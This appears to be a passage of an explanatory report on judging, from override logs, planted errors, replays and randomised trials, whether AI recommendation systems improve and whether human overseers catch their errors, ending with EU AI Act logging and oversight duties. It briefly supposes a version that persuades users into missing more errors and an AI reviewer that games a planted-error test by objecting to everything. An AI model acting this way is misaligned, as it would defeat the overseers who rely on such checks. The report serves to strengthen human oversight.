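In an invented example, 20% of a system's recommendations are wrong at first. Users override 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, so the override rate is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.22, or 22%. A year later it is 15.2%. Two quite different explanations fit that figure exactly:

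| | At first | Later, if the system is better | Later, if users are less attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations (*e*) | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| Wrong ones overridden (*h*) | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Right ones overridden (*f*) | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Override rate (*o*) | 22% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Errors that pass unnoticed, per 1,000 recommendations | 20 | 12 | 80 |

Users miss 12 errors in every 1,000 recommendations if the system has improved, but 80 if they have stopped paying attention, which is four times as many as at the start.

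In some places the override rate would barely change even if the system improved a lot. When *e* falls by one percentage point and users behave as before, *o* falls by *h* − *f* points, which is 0.85 points with the starting figures above. But *h* − *f* is zero if users override 99% of alerts whether they are right or wrong, as prescribers at the Alabama hospital may have been doing. The hospital could then cut the share of wrong alerts from 90% to 10%, and the override rate would still be 99%.

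### Other reasons for the rate to change

The cases may have become easier. Suppose the system is wrong on 10% of routine cases and 40% of hard ones. If hard cases fall from a third of the total to a fifteenth, the error rate *e* falls from 20% to 12% and the override rate drops to 15.2%, although the system has not changed.

The override rate may also fall because the system has started withholding recommendations that users would probably reject, as Cursor's Tab does, even if the ones it still shows are no better. Or the way overrides are recorded may have changed. If 68 of every 220 overrides are now logged as "deferred", the rate immediately falls from 22% to 15.2%.

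People can also come to agree with a system by learning from it. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulated 1,000 people in a world where the best action occasionally changes. Each person could try to work out the best action alone, which carried a penalty and could fail, or copy an AI without penalty. The AI copied the whole population. In the long run about 58% of people had the right answer, the same as when everyone worked alone, because copying spreads answers without adding new information. The simulation is deliberately simple and doesn't include overrides, but it suggests how users and a system could agree more often without either becoming more accurate.

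A rising override rate doesn't rule out learning either. Suppose *e* falls to 12%, but users have become more suspicious and now override 95% of wrong recommendations and 15% of right ones. The override rate rises to 24.6%, even though the system makes fewer errors and users accept only 6 wrong recommendations per 1,000. The rate could also rise because the system learned the wrong lesson from earlier overrides and users are rejecting its new recommendations.

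### Matching dates and replaying old cases

Several tests can be more informative than the override rate. They are listed roughly in order of strength, though they don't all measure the same thing.

The easiest check is to compare the dates in the override log with those in the change log. An edit that follows heavy overrides, as at Vanderbilt, only suggests that the overrides prompted it. The comparison is more useful for ruling learning out. If the override rate falls steadily for six months while the model version, rules and settings stay the same, the system can't have learned anything in that time, and the cause must be the users, the cases or how overrides are recorded.

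A stronger test is to run the old and new versions on the same *held-out* cases, meaning cases that neither version was trained on. Changes in users or in the mix of cases then can't affect the comparison. Suppose the old version is wrong on 200 of 1,000 held-out cases and the new one on 120. The new version might have corrected 110 errors and introduced 30 others. If those 30 are all dangerous overdoses, the hospital may prefer the old version, so it helps to check the individual cases as well as the totals.

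The correct answers used to judge whether a system has learned must come from a source other than its users' decisions, because a model trained to imitate overrides will match past overrides well, including the mistaken ones. Outcomes can also mislead, for the same reasons that it is risky to retrain a clinical model on them. Independent reviewers who don't know which version of the system made each recommendation are a better source, but using them is slow and expensive.

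Replaying cases works better for a drug alert or a risk score than for an agent such as Claude Code, whose early actions change the situation it faces later. Replaying also can't show how people would respond to the new version.

### Planting known errors

To measure *h*, someone can mix recommendations that are known to be wrong into the normal flow and count how many users reject, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in Claude Code. Mixing in recommendations that are known to be right gives *f*. Rearranging the formula then gives an estimate of the system's error rate:

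*e* = (*o* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

For the improved system in the example, this is (0.152 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.12. With the less attentive users, it is (0.152 − 0.04) / (0.60 − 0.04) = 0.20. The override rate was 0.152 in both cases, but we can tell them apart by using the planted recommendations.

Research on AI reviewers of scientific papers has used the same logic. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests the AI on a clean copy of each paper to measure false alarms, and on three copies with planted errors to measure detection. The 12 errors are spread across the three copies because a typical paper probably doesn't contain that many. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 planted errors, ten per paper, that doesn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence would do very well on it.

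Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Suppose the less attentive users catch 80% of the planted errors but only 60% of the real ones. The formula then gives an error rate of 0.112 / 0.76, or about 15%, and the system appears to have improved when it hasn't. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* therefore included omissions among its planted errors, such as a missing explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measure. For a prescribing system, the equivalent might be advice that gives the right dose but leaves out a necessary blood test.

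The number of planted errors also affects how precise the estimate of *h* is. If users catch 45 out of 50, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. In a hospital, somebody also has to make sure that a planted error never reaches a patient. Using invented patients would be safer, but doctors may recognise them as a test.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends planting errors regularly, partly to keep reviewers alert. It also suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, because a person who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't really reviewing it. A lack of overrides is a sensible warning sign if there are enough cases. With an error rate of 1%, 50 recommendations have about a 60% chance of containing no errors, so a careful reviewer could easily have nothing to override.

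An override rate that matches the error rate doesn't by itself show that users are catching the errors. If 200 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and a user overrides 200 at random, both rates are 20%, but the user will catch only about 40 of the errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily indicate good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases too.

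### Reviewing what users accepted

Hospital studies usually review a sample of overrides, but in the invented example this would lead to the wrong conclusion. Users of the improved system make 152 overrides per 1,000 recommendations, of which 108 (71%) are correct. The less attentive users also make 152, of which 120 (79%) are correct. Their percentage is higher because their system is worse and makes more errors for them to catch.

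The two cases differ in how many accepted recommendations are wrong. Each case has 848 of these, but 12 are wrong if the system has improved and 80 are wrong if users have stopped paying attention. A reviewer who checked 200 of them would expect to find about 3 errors in the first case and 19 in the second.

With samples of both accepted and overridden cases, a hospital can estimate *e*, *h* and *f* from real recommendations, without planting mistakes. The reviewers shouldn't know what the user decided, since that might influence them. They can also miss errors, so it helps to combine review with planted mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025), another study of AI that checks papers, had people judge whether the 316 problems the AI had flagged were real, and used 90 planted mistakes to measure how many the AI missed.

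Users' own accounts of how carefully they checked are poor evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in their work but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

### Randomising which version people use

The strongest way to find out whether a new version is better in practice is to assign users to the old or new version at random, as in Cursor's A/B tests of Composer. The trial needs to measure errors that get through, or harm to patients, as well as overrides, because the override rate can fall when users catch fewer errors. Suppose both versions are wrong 20% of the time, but the new one explains its advice more persuasively, so users catch 70% of its errors instead of 90%. If users override 5% of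 the right recommendations from either version, the override rate is 18% for the new version and 22% for the old one. A company that looked only at that rate would choose the new version, even though it lets through 60 errors per 1,000 recommendations instead of 20.

### Showing that overrides were the cause

Even a perfect trial of two versions can't show whether overrides made the new one better, because more training data or a better design could also explain the improvement. To isolate the effect of overrides, a developer can train two versions from the same starting point on the same cases, one with the override records and one without, and compare them.

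Suppose the old version is wrong on 20% of held-out cases, the version retrained without overrides on 14%, and the version retrained with them on 12%. The error rate fell by eight percentage points, but the overrides account for only two of them, because retraining without overrides would have cut it by six. Someone who compared only the old version with the final one would credit the overrides with all eight.

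When people edit alert rules by hand, a hospital could test whether overrides lead to edits by sending the maintainers the override records for a randomly chosen half of the rules. If the hospital had 200 rules, and over the next year the maintainers edited 30 of the 100 whose records they were sent and 12 of the other 100, the records probably prompted about 18 of the 30 edits. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the edits were good.

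Outsiders can sometimes run a test of this kind without the company's help. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, studied whether rejecting videos on TikTok changes what the app recommends. They set up an account that showed interest in one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting), then copied its viewing history into four new accounts. Two skipped every video, while the other two watched videos on the topic and then marked them "Not Interested". All four ran at the same time for 200 videos, and they repeated the experiment five times for each topic.

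Both kinds of rejection reduced unwanted content, and "Not Interested" usually worked better than skipping. In the next stage, one clone from each pair began watching the topic again while the other kept rejecting it. Many of the accounts that resumed watching soon had feeds full of the topic, especially when the topic was cooking or fitness. Because the clones in each pair had the same history up to that point, the difference must have come largely from what they did next.

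The experiment is good evidence that rejections affect an account's feed, but it doesn't show that TikTok discards them later, because an account that starts watching cooking videos again gives the app a newer, contradictory signal. The experiment also looked only at individual feeds, so it can't show whether the rejections changed the underlying model for other people.

Results like these may not last. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. It recommends repeated audits, partly to separate changes in the algorithm from changes in the videos people post.

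### Why users' impressions are unreliable

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* that giving feedback can itself change what people think of a system. Asking users whether a system has learned from them may therefore be unreliable, though it would be much easier than analyzing an override log.

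In one study, 153 people viewed 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes around what a computer had supposedly identified as human faces. Everyone judged whether each result was right. One group also corrected the mistakes, by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and was told that the system would use these corrections to update itself between rounds. A 45-second pause after each round made this more believable. In fact there was no model, and the researchers had drawn all the boxes in advance so that accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%. Every participant saw 18 errors in total.

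People who made corrections rated the system as less accurate and trusted it less than people who didn't, whether or not its accuracy improved. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people who saw the system improve after their corrections to trust it more. They suggest that correcting an error takes effort and makes the error more memorable.

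Participants could generally tell whether accuracy had gone up or down, and making corrections had no detectable effect on their ability to do so. They were worse at identifying the cause. Among those who made corrections, people who saw accuracy rise were more likely to agree that the system was using their input correctly than people who saw it stay the same, although their input had no effect. A doctor who complains about an alert and later sees it improve could make the same mistake.

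The experiment took about 14 minutes and required everyone in the correcting group to respond to every image. Doctors and programmers can usually choose when to comment, and they use the same system for years, so the effect on their trust may differ.

Users can also fail to notice changes they caused. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* describes a randomised experiment with volunteers from a group of 22,722 YouTube users. The "Don't recommend channel" button prevented 43% of recommendations similar to a video the user had rejected, and "Not interested" prevented 11%. These effects are small enough that a user who keeps seeing unwanted videos could easily miss them, and people in the accompanying research felt that the buttons did nothing. Mozilla, which was campaigning for better controls, agreed with them, although its own figures show that the buttons had an effect.

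### What the log needs to contain

The usual record of who rejected what, and when, isn't enough for most of these tests. A more useful log would have these fields:

| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Version of the rule or model, with its thresholds and settings | Matching changes in the override rate to changes in the system |
| The input and the exact recommendation | Running the same case on a later version |
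| Whether the recommendation appeared, when, and to whom | Calculating a rate over everything users saw |
| Type of recommendation | Comparing like with like |
| The response, including "ignored" and "deferred", and the time it took | Separating refusals from silence, and noticing instant approvals |
| What the user did instead | Telling a complete rejection from a small correction |
| The reason, in the user's own words if possible | Finding the fault |
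| The later outcome and any independent review | Estimating *e*, *h* and *f* |
| Whether the case was real or planted, and the user's group in any trial | Keeping test cases out of the ordinary figures, and comparing versions |
| Whether the record entered later training, and for which version | Tracing an override to a new model |

Hospitals that don't separate recommendations by type may combine problems that need different repairs. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) recommends keeping software alerts separate from bedside monitor alarms, which a loose sensor may set off.

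The last field is the most likely to be missing, because it links the hospital's log to the developer's training records. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends giving each dataset and training run a unique identifier, so that a developer can reconstruct how a model was built. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) propose one continuous record covering the source data, the recommendation, the decision, its effects and any feedback. An investigator with such a record could trace a rejected recommendation to any later models trained on it.

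Detailed logs have drawbacks. Storing the full input means keeping more copies of patients' data. If managers use review times to judge staff, people may leave each alert open for a few extra seconds without reading it, and the recorded times will no longer be useful.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law that deals with both logs and overrides. Its duties for "high-risk" systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments now in force have delayed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, so it probably doesn't cover a simple hand-written rule like the tramadol warning. An ordinary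 coding assistant is probably not high-risk.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works in use. But the Act specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those fields include the period of use, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result, but not rejections, reasons or the model version.

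A provider could therefore comply by keeping a log that is useless for studying overrides, at least if regulators read Article 12 narrowly. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a broader reading, under which logging only inputs, outputs and versions would not be enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI. It proposes also recording when a person exercised oversight, any attempts to correct a misunderstanding, and who made the final decision.

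The current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it and to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes this as a capability standard, since it concerns whether a person can override the system. The standard doesn't set a target for how often people should do so or require the system to respond differently next time.

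Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use these systems (called deployers in the Act) must monitor them and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is a short time for studying whether a system has learned. If a company retrains its model every December, a hospital that keeps logs only for the minimum period could delete January's overrides by August, before anyone could compare them with the new version.

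The Act comes closest to regulating learning in the European Commission's *Article 15*. If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. The Act's term for this is a feedback loop. The intensive care model whose false predictions of death became recorded deaths is an extreme example. A milder example would be a system that treats habitual approvals as proof that its recommendations were right. It is less clear how the rule applies to a locked model that its maker replaces once a year.

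None of these four articles requires a provider to learn from overrides. The European Commission's *Article 72* comes closest, requiring providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, including data that deployers may supply. That data could include override records, but the article doesn't mention them. The Commission's *Recital 155* says monitoring is meant to ensure that providers "can take into account" experience of a system's use when improving it, wording that makes improvement possible but doesn't require it.

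Overrides could still create an obligation indirectly. Article 15 requires providers to declare how accurate a system is and to maintain appropriate accuracy throughout its life. If a hospital's overrides led to an investigation that found the system much less accurate than declared, the provider would probably have to act. It could raise a threshold, retrain on data from other hospitals or withdraw the product, all without using the overrides as training data. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by September 2, 2027, and could use them to ask providers what they do with overrides.
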